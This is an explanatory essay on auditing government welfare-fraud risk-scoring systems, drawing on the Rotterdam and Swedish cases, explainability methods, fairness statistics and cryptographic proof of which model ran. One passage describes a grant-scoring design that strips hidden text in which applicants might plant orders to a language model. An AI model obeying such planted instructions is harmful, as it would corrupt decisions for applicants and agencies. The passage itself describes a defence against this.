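Journalists at the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports worked with the magazine WIRED to examine government risk-scoring systems. They sent more than 100 requests for information in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam gave them more than anyone else did (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes what they received over nearly two years. The city first released its training code, a list of the variables and their relative importance, evaluations of the model's performance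 and a handbook for its data scientists. It later released the trained model. Citing privacy, it refused to release the training data, which consisted of records of past investigations. It sent charts instead, and the journalists found real rows of data, without names, in the source code of the file that displayed them. The city confirmed that this had been a mistake.

With these materials they could run the model themselves. To test the effect of gender, they made two copies of the training data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Any difference between a person's two scores had to come from the gender entry. They also compared how often real groups landed in the top tenth of scores. They did this for all 315 variables and repeated the tests on artificial data, in case the model behaved unusually on the records it had learned from.

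Women, young people, parents, people with roommates, and people with money or addiction problems scored higher. So did people who spoke Dutch poorly, and language is a close stand-in for ethnic origin. The city's own evaluation showed that the model was only 50% better at predicting fraud than choosing people at random. (The benefit office's points table found four times as many overpayments as a random draw would.) The model's code contained a script to check whether people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores. The handbook didn't mention it, and Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it.

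A higher score for women doesn't in itself show that the model was wrong about women. The journalists would have needed the results of investigations for each group to judge that, and they didn't have them. The people in the training data were also not typical of all welfare recipients. The rows had no names, so nobody could compare them with a person's actual circumstances, and the journalists could learn little about errors in the inputs even with this exceptional access. The objection to the language variables depends less on accuracy. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination to select people as high risk on the basis of language.

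Rotterdam had already paused the model in 2021. The city told the journalists that its own assessments had found bias it could not remove. The WIRED article, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, gives more weight to outside auditors, who found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of the model's data could bias its results.

### Queries, internals and documents

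Audits differ in how much access the auditor gets. With the most limited access, queries only, the auditor submits cases and receives scores or flags. Even so, sixteen queries are enough to find out what the benefit office's system does with every combination of its four criteria, and an auditor who submitted the same sixteen cases every month would soon notice a lower cut-off. Rotterdam's gender test also needed only a way to run the model, a list of its inputs and realistic profiles to enter, so nobody had to read the model itself.

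That list is essential, and agencies often withhold it. Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that outsiders still don't know all the inputs of Fraudcaster, a fraud-detection product sold to US cities and states, despite extensive records requests. Queries also can't cover every combination of inputs in a large model. If each of Rotterdam's 315 inputs had only two possible values, the number of combinations would have 95 digits. An auditor also learns nothing about Anna's address from queries, because the auditor makes up the addresses used in them.

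An auditor with access to the internals can read the weights, the code and the model file. She can look up the cut-off instead of inferring it, see which inputs the model relies on most, and run as many tests as she likes without the agency knowing what she is testing. She may also find things that no query would reveal, such as the bias check in Rotterdam's code. The journalists could not tell from the code alone whether the city had ever run that check, and learned the answer from the city.

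To help answer questions like that, a supervisor should also ask for the surrounding documents, including contracts, definitions of variables, test reports, handbooks and minutes of decisions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US rights organisation, obtained several agencies' contracts for Fraudcaster. The contracts listed validation tests that the vendor had to deliver, so EPIC knew what to ask for next. The agencies refused to release the results, and some called the tests proprietary or confidential.

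Verma and colleagues describe an external audit as one that covers datasets, models, technical documents and logs, and may include interviews with the people involved. They note that an organisation's own staff usually have the easiest access when they carry out an internal audit, but their findings rarely reach outsiders. They also report that developers often regard documentation as optional and too slow for their work. An auditor with full access rights may therefore find that nobody wrote down why a criterion was chosen.

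### What vendors disclose when governments ask

Many agencies buy their systems and have to rely on the vendor for these records. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, developed the AI FactSheet for vendors to provide them. The form has 23 open-ended questions about a product's design, data, testing and intended use, and more than 300 public bodies use it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is based on an examination of 39 completed forms and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from government.

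Governments hoped to use the form to assess risks before buying, while vendors often treated it as advertising or a low-risk formality. The answers often lacked the detail on design and testing that an agency would need to make a decision. Vendors had reason to say little because the forms are voluntary and often public, and a frank answer could help a competitor or create legal risk. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether the answers are accurate.

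Kuehnert and colleagues nonetheless think the forms are useful for starting a conversation, provided that testing or outside evaluation follows. Their findings may not carry over fully to risk scoring, because the vendors they interviewed mostly sold other products, such as tools for answering residents' questions or evaluating proposals. A company whose product helps decide who is investigated for fraud may face tougher questions from its customers, but it also has more to lose by answering them.

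The agency may not have the answers either. Kuehnert and colleagues cite research by Brauneis and Goodman, who sent records requests to 42 US agencies and found that governments consistently lacked basic information about the systems they used, including their training data and inputs. Such an agency cannot give a supervisor a list of indicators, even if its staff are willing to help.

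## Why does supervision depend on the system being explainable?

A supervisor can have every file on a system and still not know why it flagged someone. Anyone with a copy of Rotterdam's welfare model could recalculate a person's score exactly, but would get only numbers from its 500 decision trees. To compare the system with the law, a lawyer needs an explanation such as "she scored high because she shares a flat and speaks poor Dutch", which those numbers don't provide.

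The argument for explainability has four steps:

1. The law requires an authority to act on reasons that are relevant and lawful.
2. A supervisor must therefore compare the reasons the authority used with the reasons the law allows.
3. This comparison needs a true account of the reasons used.
4. If a system yields no such account, nobody can check it in this respect, even with full access to its code.

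Rystrøm and colleagues point out that administrative law in most democracies requires authorities to give reasons for consequential decisions. This rule clearly covers a refusal of benefits, but it may not cover a flag, which only selects a claim for review. An office that picks some claims by lot, for example, has no reason for picking a particular person. The office may not need a reason to select someone, but any reason it does use must be a permitted one. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights takes that view of selection by language.

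A supervisor can make only part of the comparison by reading the list of inputs. If nationality isn't on the list, nationality itself can't be one of the system's criteria. But the list doesn't show how the system uses the inputs that are on it. Rotterdam's list included language skills, and the list alone could not show whether poor Dutch raised a score, lowered it or hardly mattered.

The account also has to be true, since a false one may look lawful. If a system gives points for poor Dutch but the office reports that it picked a woman for her shared flat, the supervisor approves the selection based on a false reason. The account doesn't have to be complete, because a supervisor can find out whether age raised a score without understanding the other 314 inputs.

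Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity for independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not the system is explainable. Yet they also list the lack of explainability among the significant barriers to auditing. The two statements are compatible because an audit covers many questions, and only the question of why the model produced a result requires an explanation of the model. Without one, an auditor can still find out whether the address data were current, who approved the cut-off and how many flags were right.

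A supervisor with full access to an opaque model can confirm or dismiss a particular suspicion about the reasons for its scores. In Rotterdam, journalists tested whether gender affected the scores and got a true answer without interpreting any of the model's decision trees. But a supervisor can't test every combination of inputs, so she can't rule out reasons that nobody has thought to test, such as a penalty that applies only to young mothers with roommates.

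### Explaining the system and explaining one result

A global explanation describes how a system works across all cases, and a local explanation gives the reasons for one result. The two can identify different factors as most important. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives an example from lending, where income may carry half the weight in a model overall while credit history decides one applicant's case.

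The same is true of the benefit office's points table. Across all claimants, the shared address affects scores the most. But if the system flags a claimant who lives alone, the shared address adds nothing to her score, and she would not have been flagged without the missed appointment, which has the smallest weight in the table.

| Supervisor | Question | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Body that approves a system before use | Does it rely only on permitted criteria? | Of the whole system |
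| Court or ombudsman with one complaint | Why did it flag this person? | Of one result |
| Auditor who checks a system in use | Does it still work as approved? | Of the whole system, plus a sample of single results |

A court may start with an explanation of one person's score and then need a global explanation of the system. If it finds that the missed appointment was a recording error, it can correct the case and stop. But if it rules that counting missed appointments is unlawful, it needs the global explanation to see who else the ruling affects.

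Combining explanations of individual scores is an imperfect way to explain the whole system. A feature that adds 2 points to the scores of half of all claimants and subtracts 2 from the rest has an average effect of zero, so a summary based on averages would make an influential feature look irrelevant. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) complained in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* that researchers had built most explanation methods without a clear user or purpose in mind.

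### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model serves as its own explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes this explanation as an exact representation of the model's logic, whereas a post-hoc explanation is an approximation that may not reflect how the model reached its result. The difference matters when a supervisor finds something odd, such as a shared address adding 3 points to a person's risk score. The office has to defend the 3 points if they appear in the model's points table. If they are a post-hoc estimate, the office can reply that the estimate is wrong, and the supervisor must settle that before she can turn to the legal question.

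An exact explanation can still be hard to understand, however, as Allegheny County's 126 weights show. The argument above is for a true account of the reasons, whatever the type of model, so a post-hoc explanation that accurately describes the model would be enough.

One common explanation method, LIME, creates thousands of slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula approximates how the model behaves for similar cases. Two other kinds of explanation, Shapley values and counterfactuals, are easiest to understand from a small example.

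Suppose a model gives 5 points only if features A and B are both present, the cut-off is 5, and a claimant has both. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the features:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 5 |
| B, then A | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The values add up to the difference between the claimant's score and the starting score, here 5 minus 0. With *d* features there are *d*! orders, and in *s*!(*d* − *s* − 1)! of them a given group of *s* other features, and no others, comes before the feature being valued. The formula weights the group by that share of the orders. Calculating the values directly requires running the model on every combination of features, which is impractical for a large model. KernelSHAP therefore uses a sample of combinations, while TreeSHAP uses a shortcut that only works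 for decision trees.

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change that would alter the result. Here, removing either A or B cancels the flag.

Both explanations are correct, but a supervisor who learns that the office had no right to use B could draw different conclusions from them. The Shapley values seem to show that B was half of the reason for the flag and that the other half would remain without it. The counterfactual shows that the claimant would not have been flagged without B. If the model instead gave 5 points when A, B or both were present, the Shapley values would still be 2.5 and 2.5, because whichever feature comes first adds all 5 points. But removing B would no longer change anything, and the claimant would have faced the same investigation under a lawful system. A court that must decide whether an unlawful criterion made a difference to someone should therefore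 ask for a counterfactual.

Counterfactuals also have a weakness, because there may be several smallest changes and someone has to choose which to report. In the first model, an office could truthfully tell the supervisor that removing A would cancel the flag, without ever mentioning B. People can also disagree about which change is smaller, such as moving house or opening fewer bank accounts.

Shapley values also depend on how an absent feature is defined. The calculation above set it to zero. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight definitions, several of which replace the absent feature with values from other people's records. Suppose half of all claimants have A, a tenth have B, and the two are unrelated. If the program uses values from random claimants, A's share falls to about 1.4 and B's rises to about 3.4, for the same person and the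 same model. The first calculation compares her with someone who has neither feature, while the second compares her with a typical claimant and so gives the rarer feature more credit.

One of the eight definitions fills the gap only with values from people who resemble the claimant in other respects. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that the results then reflect correlations in the data rather than the model's behaviour. A feature the model ignores may get credit because it tends to occur alongside one the model uses. That might interest a researcher studying the population, but it gives a wrong answer to a supervisor asking which reasons the system used.

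### When explanations disagree

Researchers have found that explanation methods often contradict each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an earlier study in which six methods, tested on four benchmarks, ranked the features of each case by importance. The median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The 2026 paper argues that many such contradictions are only apparent, because the methods calculate different quantities. It recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, treat absent features in the same way and use enough samples before concluding that they really disagree.

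The advice to check first which output is being explained matters because the score and the flag can have different explanations. In the benefit office, a claimant with a shared address, a changing income and a new account scores 7. The Shapley values for her score are the points themselves, 3, 2 and 2, so the address gets 43% of the credit. For the flag, the address gets 67%, because in four of the six possible orders it brings her score up to the cut-off. An office and its supervisor could argue at length over these two figures even though both are correct.

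*XALIGN* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME can disagree about the same model, both on how much a feature matters and on whether it pushes the result up or down. This may happen where there are few data or features interact. On a standard set of German credit records, the methods agreed on the main factors, including the length and amount of the loan. *XALIGN* treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust.

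Agreement between KernelSHAP and LIME doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. Both methods test a model on artificial cases that may never occur in life, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment, so they can share an error. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes this problem and cites research in which grouping ages into bands changed the apparent importance of features, even though the trained model stayed the same. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

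An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually does, which is a separate question from whether it agrees with another explanation. One way to test faithfulness is to remove features in order of their supposed importance and measure how quickly the model's confidence in its prediction falls. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues applied this test and several others to their eight definitions, and no definition did best on every test. A vendor who is allowed to choose both the definition and the test therefore has a good chance of reporting a high score.

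*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used a more direct test, comparing Shapley-based values for 116 features inside language models with the effects of changing those features. In one of its two set-ups, the correlation was 0.26 for how much a feature mattered and about zero for the direction of its effect. A supervisor with values like these would have a rough idea of which features mattered, but not whether they counted for or against a person. Benefit records are far simpler than the inside of a language model, so explanations of a fraud score may well be more accurate.

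A supervisor also cannot rely on how convincing an explanation seems. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, complete 3,735 case reviews with and without explanations. None of the eight definitions tested reliably improved the participants' accuracy, but several made them more confident.

Replacing a model can also change the reasons behind its flags, even if the flags stay the same. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and one linear model on each of 24 datasets and looked only at cases where all five gave the same yes-or-no prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, two models ranked the features very differently (a correlation below 0.5). The average correlation was 0.68 between tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the linear one. One dataset came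 from COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending. Among defendants whom a tree-based model and the linear model both rated high-risk, the tree-based model relied most on previous convictions and the linear model on age.

This is a preprint by a single author, and the figures probably overstate the problem. The explanations for the two kinds of model came from different programs, and two models that both output "yes" may have produced quite different scores. But the basic finding is plausible and supports the argument for explainability. Two offices could produce identical lists of flagged people, one based on earlier overpayments and the other on age, and the law might allow only the first.

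### Do readable models predict less well?

If interpretable models were as accurate as opaque ones, an agency would have little reason to accept approximate explanations. In Allegheny County, a random forest was barely more accurate than a readable regression. Evidence from other records about people mostly shows similarly small differences.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares two ways of predicting long-term unemployment from the records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. One is a four-level decision tree, small enough to fit on a page. The other is CatBoost, a program that builds the same general type of model as Rotterdam's. The small tree's R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains, was 5% lower. The tree was also 1% to 8% worse at finding the people most at risk, on a measure equivalent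 to recall.

For the benefit office, an 8% loss would mean finding 184 overpayments instead of 200. To find the other 16, it would have to open at least 87 more files, most of them belonging to people who had not been overpaid. That is a real burden, though modest beside the 1,000 files it already opens. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues find that checking more people usually helps more than improving the predictions. But they assume that a false positive does no harm, which is reasonable when the office offers help with finding work but not when it investigates fraud.

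*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) also examines long-term unemployment and finds that a simple rule based on a person's history with the employment agency captures nearly all the useful information in the agency's data. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) finds a similar pattern beyond jobseekers, with complex models barely better than a very simple benchmark for the median outcome. A more complex model can't improve predictions much when the data contain little information about someone's future.

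Other evidence, however, suggests that the usual interpretable models are less accurate. In Thackshanaramana's experiments, the best tree-based model averaged 82.7% accuracy and the linear model 79.2%. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its new kind of neural network beat the usual interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. The network's developers had an interest in that result, but they also present their network as interpretable, so they are not simply defending opaque models.

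*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that the supposed trade-off comes from comparing opaque models with overly crude simple ones. A plain linear model must change the predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount for every year of age. A generalised additive model can use a separate curve for each feature, so the predicted risk can fall with age and then level off. A supervisor can still look at and question each curve.

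Billa and colleagues tested seven interpretable methods on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and found that the ranking of the methods changed from one dataset to another. An agency that has tried only one interpretable model has therefore not shown that such models fail, and it has to try several on its own data. Models designed to be especially compact took considerably longer to train, but an agency trains a model only when it builds or updates it.

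Newer opaque models may narrow the gap by becoming easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) adapts a large pre-trained model so that people can see how much weight it gives each past case in a prediction. Across 55 datasets, the adapted versions performed within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable opaque version. But a neural network still determines which past cases count as similar, so a supervisor can see which cases influenced a prediction but not why they were chosen.

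Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a model with limited complexity may fit the majority well but do badly on minorities and unusual cases. Average accuracy can hide this, so a supervisor should ask for readable and opaque models to be compared separately for each group. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a 2022 study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

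An agency that wants to use an opaque model on tabular records should therefore have to show what it gains on its own data. The gain is often, but not always, too small to justify giving up an exact explanation.

### Justification and explanation

Górski argues that the right to explanation in EU law covers a legal justification for the decision as well as a technical explanation. A judge has to justify her decision by setting out the facts, the legal provisions and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to describe the mental process that produced it. Philosophers distinguish how someone arrives at a conclusion (the context of discovery) from how she defends it (the context of justification). On this view, Shapley values belong to the context of discovery and are mainly useful to developers. Górski calls a right to explanation that provides only such values a "regulatory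 fiction".

Much of this is right. A supervisor who learns that a shared address added 3 points to a risk score still doesn't know why the office is allowed to count it against anyone. Górski also cites experiments in which lawyers were unsure what to make of technical explanations because they were used to facts and chains of argument. He writes about consumer credit, but lawyers who supervise government systems are likely to have the same difficulty.

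A good justification does not make the explanation unnecessary, though. We can assess a judge's written reasons without knowing her thoughts because the reasons are supposed to be sufficient on their own, and a higher court can check them against the file. Górski mentions an American case on COMPAS in which the courts accepted an unexplained score because the decision had a separate rationale. A flag usually has no separate rationale. The office opened a claimant's file because of her score, so justifying that choice requires knowing what the score was based on. An official who doesn't know may argue plausibly for a selection that actually depended on the claimant's language skills.

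The justification Górski proposes depends on an explanation of the system. He cites European guidance that a justification should state which data went into a profile, why those data are relevant, how the profile was built and how it is used in the decision. An office can argue on legal grounds that its criteria are relevant, but it needs an accurate account of the system to describe how it built and used the profile.

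He suggests that language models could one day draft these justifications from the output of explanation methods, with fixed rules to guard against invented facts. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a language model's account of a decision can sound authoritative without reflecting the decision's actual basis. A supervisor would have to check each draft against the scoring model, which would require an explanation she could trust.

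## Can an opaque system be supervised by testing its results?

A supervisor who cannot get an explanation she trusts can still measure what a system does to people. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it did. Someone defending an opaque risk score can argue that a wrong flag does the same harm whatever produced it, and that counting wrong flags shows what the system actually did, which a post-hoc explanation may not. The legal test for indirect discrimination also starts from effects, namely whether a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage.

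On this view, a supervisor should do three things, none of which requires understanding the model: compare error rates between groups, vary one input at a time to see whether the score changes, and demand technical proof that the office ran the system it announced.

### Comparing two groups of claimants

Suppose the benefit office's 10,000 claims come from two groups, perhaps people born in the country (A) and people born abroad (B).

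| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Overpaid | 400 | 100 |
| Flagged | 600 | 400 |
| Rightly flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 440 | 360 |
| Recall | 40% | 40% |
| Precision | 26.7% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 5.8% | 18.9% |

In both groups, 5% of claims are overpaid, and the system finds 40% of those. But an honest claimant in group B is more than three times as likely to be investigated as one in group A. An office that published only the system's recall, the share of overpaid claims it finds, could still claim to treat everyone equally.

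The table doesn't show why. People in group B may rent rooms more often and so get 3 points for a shared address. The municipal register may be slower to delete their former lodgers. If the model is opaque, it may have learned a pattern nobody suspects. The figures would look the same in all three cases, but the office would have to drop a criterion in the first, clean up a register in the second and rebuild the model in the third.

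A gap in false positive rates can also arise when a system is equally good at judging both groups. Suppose 200 people in group B were overpaid instead of 100, and the system had the same precision and recall there as in group A. It would flag 300 people in group B, 80 of them rightly. The other 220 would be 12.2% of the group's 1,800 honest claimants, still double the rate in group A. If *p* is the share of overpaid claims in a group, then

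false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × *p* / (1 − *p*)

so groups with different values of *p* cannot have the same precision, recall and false positive rate, unless the system makes no false flags or finds nothing. Someone has to decide which measure should be equal, and statistics can't settle that. In the table above, though, the office can't use this defence, because *p* is 5% in both groups.

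### Changing one input at a time

To look for a cause, a supervisor can copy a claimant's record, change one entry and compare the two scores, as journalists did with gender in Rotterdam's welfare model. If she changes the claimant's group but the system doesn't use that information, no score will change. The office could then present this result as proof of neutrality, even though honest people in group B still face three times the risk of being flagged.

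She will learn more by changing inputs that correlate with group membership. Suppose she removes the shared address from the records of the 360 wrongly flagged people in group B, and 300 of them lose their flags. The address now looks like the main cause. She still doesn't know whether those 300 people really shared an address, or whether the office can lawfully count it against them.

Testing random cases is a poor way to find rules that rarely apply. A rule that affects one case in 10,000 would affect 200 people in a country with two million claimants, but the chance that 1,000 random cases would all miss it is about 90% (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). A checker who can't read the code would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of hitting the rule at least once, and might not notice a single odd flag. A checker who can read the code has a much easier job, because she can see where the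 program starts to treat cases differently and then test one case of each kind.

All these tests also depend on the supervisor testing the system that the office actually uses. Volkswagen's engine software detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them. Even without cheating, an office may hand over version 3 of a program after its staff have moved on to version 4.

### Proving which system ran

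Cryptography can help with that problem. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that technical tools can do more for fairness than insisting on transparency. Kim responds to their proposal in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017). The first aim of Kroll and colleagues is procedural regularity, which means that an authority should be able to prove that it applied the same rule to everyone, that it fixed the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect, and that anyone with the rule and the data can reproduce each result.

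The main tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The benefit office could use one as follows:

1. Before the year begins, the office puts its program, points table and cut-off into a file. It adds a long random number, called the opening key, and computes a short fingerprint from the two. Nobody can feasibly find a different file and key with the same fingerprint.
2. It publishes the fingerprint, for example in the official gazette. Readers can't work out the points from it.
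3. It makes similar commitments to each claimant's data and result.
4. If a claimant sues, the office gives the court the files and keys. The court recomputes the fingerprints, runs the program on her data and checks that the result matches.

The random key matters because a points table is easy to guess. If each of the four weights lies between 0 and 9 and the cut-off between 1 and 20, only 200,000 tables are possible. If the fingerprint were made without a key, anyone who knew the layout of the file could use a laptop to compute the fingerprint of every possible table and see which one matched.

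After publication, the office can't change the rule to suit a particular case without leaving a trace. It can still refuse to unseal the file, or it may have sealed a meaningless one. A court would then know that the office had misbehaved but not what it was hiding, and might have to assume the worst.

A zero-knowledge proof closes part of this gap without a lawsuit. It lets the office prove to anyone that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result, while keeping all three secret. The office could also prove that a claimant's score would have been the same if the record had listed the other gender.

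Such proofs take a lot of computing. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers them impractical for large language models and proposes a hardware-based method called remote attestation. Bicakci's example is a funding agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals and wants to hide its marking scheme so that applicants don't write for the machine. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor sealed off from the operating system and from the company that hosts the computer.

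1. The agency signs a list of fingerprints for the approved model, marking scheme, instructions and supporting software, and enters it in a public log.
2. When a proposal arrives, the agency records a fingerprint of the original file. It then removes hidden text, where an applicant might have placed orders to the model, and records what it found along with a fingerprint of the cleaned version.
3. The processor takes fingerprints of what is loaded into the sealed area and signs them with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signature also covers a fresh number from the verifier, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
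4. An independent verifier compares these fingerprints with the agency's list.
5. The model scores the proposal. Before the result leaves the sealed area, the system signs a record that ties together the original file, the cleaned text, the software, the result and the time.

An auditor can later use that record to confirm that the approved model scored the proposal the applicant had submitted and that nobody altered the score afterwards. The auditor doesn't need to see the model. But the check still depends on trusting the chip manufacturer, and Bicakci notes that an agency would have a conflict of interest if it kept its own list of approved fingerprints. The paper describes a design and reports no trial of it. Bicakci is also affiliated with an information security company.

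In the benefit office, records like these would have revealed the lowered cut-off that caught Carla. They would not have helped Anna, with her outdated address, or Ben, with his seasonal wages, because the approved version would have flagged them both. Kim objects more broadly that the causes of bias often lie in social processes outside the code, so technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes. Bicakci accepts a similar limit and doesn't claim that attestation shows that a model is fair or that its criteria are valid.

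### When the outcomes or the groups are unknown

The comparison between groups A and B assumed that somebody knew the truth about all 10,000 claims. The office knows it only for the 1,000 claims it flagged, unless it also checks a random sample of the rest.

Even then, the supervisor can set limits on the false positive rate. If she assumes that no more than a fifth of the claims in either group are overpaid, the rate must lie between 5.6% and 6.9% in group A and between 18.4% and 22.5% in group B, so it is clearly higher in group B. But on the same assumption, recall could be anywhere from 10% to 100% in both groups, so she could not tell whether the system misses far more overpayments in one group than in the other.

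Known outcomes can be misleading too. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its staff's earlier decisions as examples. The program reproduced the staff's bias against women and people with an immigrant background. A test that treated those earlier decisions as the right answers would have found few errors. Similarly, if fraud investigators search some people's files more thoroughly than others', they will find more mistakes in those files, and the system's flags will look well founded.

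Supervisors may also lack data on who belongs to which group. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined seven agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency and the police. The agencies were unsure which methods data protection law allowed, and this hampered their efforts to look for ethnic discrimination. The auditors recommended that agencies explore methods that use personal data as well as methods that don't.

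Without using data on protected characteristics, a program can sort cases into clusters with similar inputs and look for clusters with unusually many wrong flags. It might find, for instance, that the system wrongly flags 30% of young claimants in rented rooms. A person then has to judge whether that cluster corresponds to a group the law protects. A search of hundreds of clusters will find some bad ones by chance, so the supervisor should check each finding on cases that the search didn't use. If members of a disadvantaged group are spread thinly over many clusters, the search will miss them.

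Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had enough data to compare results across groups for the model it used to vet Universal Credit payments. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the department's internal assessment of February 2024 found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but with thousands of cases even a small gap can be statistically significant, so a supervisor would also have to check how large the gaps were.

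### Sweden: the outcomes without the model

The most thorough outside test of this kind was of a model that Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used to select parents for investigation. The parents had claimed temporary parental benefit, which compensates people who stay home from work with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes three years of refused requests, beginning in October 2021. The agency withheld the code, the inputs and even the number of people the model had flagged, because it said fraudsters could use the information. As an experiment, the journalists requested figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and the agency called those confidential too.

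They got their data from ISF, the body that supervises the agency. ISF had examined the model in 2018 and concluded that it did not ensure equal treatment, which the agency disputed. ISF released the data behind its report. The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017 and showed whether investigators had found a mistake in each case. The model had selected 5,082 of these people, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

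The journalists could run the test because the random cases showed how often each group made mistakes when no model had chosen whom to check. They also used the random cases to estimate the size of each group. Men made up 43.94% of these cases, which implies about 430,000 men among the 977,730 applicants. To see whether chance could explain the differences, the journalists drew 10,000 new samples from the data and repeated the comparisons.

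| Comparison | Selected by the model | Wrongly flagged, among people without mistakes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 1.5 times as likely | 1.7 times as likely | 0.93 times as high |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish background | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No university degree, compared with a degree | 3.3 times | 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Income below the median, compared with above | 3.0 times | 3 times | 1.09 times |

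The evidence is strongest for women. They made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, yet the model flagged them more often, and its flags were less often correct for them. For the other three groups, the agency could reply that its flags were correct more often than for their comparison groups. But these groups also made up a larger share of the people flagged than of the people with mistakes in the random sample, which weakens that defence.

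These ratios compare small numbers. The model selected about 0.5% of applicants, so an honest parent in any of these groups was unlikely to be investigated. The data also record mistakes, not fraud, and the agency partly decides where the line between them falls. Its fraud estimates treat an application as fraudulent if it has at least two wrongly paid days, which covers nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes. If the agency required four days, the share would fall to just over 6%.

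The journalists ran the same data through a fairness check that the agency had designed itself. The first step compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. A group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. The second step applies only to groups that fail the first. It compares the group's share of the selected people with its share of the correct selections, and allows a difference of up to 10 points. Only people with higher education failed the first step, because their share had halved, and they passed the second. The agency could therefore have kept using the model unchanged.

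The first step can miss a large difference between groups, as groups A and B show. Group B has 20% of the claims and 40% of the flags. Its share of the flags is double its share of the claims, so it fails the first step. But if the office had wrongly flagged 20 fewer people in group B, the group would have had 38.8% of the flags and passed. Nobody would then have taken the second step, which the group would have clearly failed with a difference of almost 19 points.

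Lighthouse Reports says that the agency did not dispute the analysis but argued that selection is no disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision. The journalists acknowledge that they cannot explain how the bias arose, that the data date from 2017, and that they couldn't examine combinations such as women with a foreign background. Because they had data on outcomes in Sweden but did not have the model, they could measure its errors but couldn't trace them to an input. In Rotterdam, they had been able to run the model but had no data on outcomes.

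In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry. It cited the journalists' investigation in its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. In November IMY closed the case without deciding whether the model had been lawful, because the practice it had meant to examine had ended (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped in order to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI regulation. It had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now supply data on absences.

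The authority has since begun examining Sweden's Public Employment Service, which uses a statistical system to help decide which jobseekers may join a support programme, as Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026) reports. This time its inspectors plan to have staff demonstrate the system live, according to Dagens PS's *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas*. During the visit, planned for late November 2026, they will also question technicians, lawyers and managers. They will then interview the case workers who use the system, to find out whether a person really makes the decision.

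### What a supervisor can learn from tests

| Question | Can testing answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the system wrongly flag one group more often? | Yes, with data on groups and reliable outcomes |
| Does a particular input affect the score? | Yes, if someone thinks to test it |
| Did the office run the approved version? | Yes, with commitments or attestation |
| Why did the system flag this person? | Partly: tests can identify changes that would cancel the flag |
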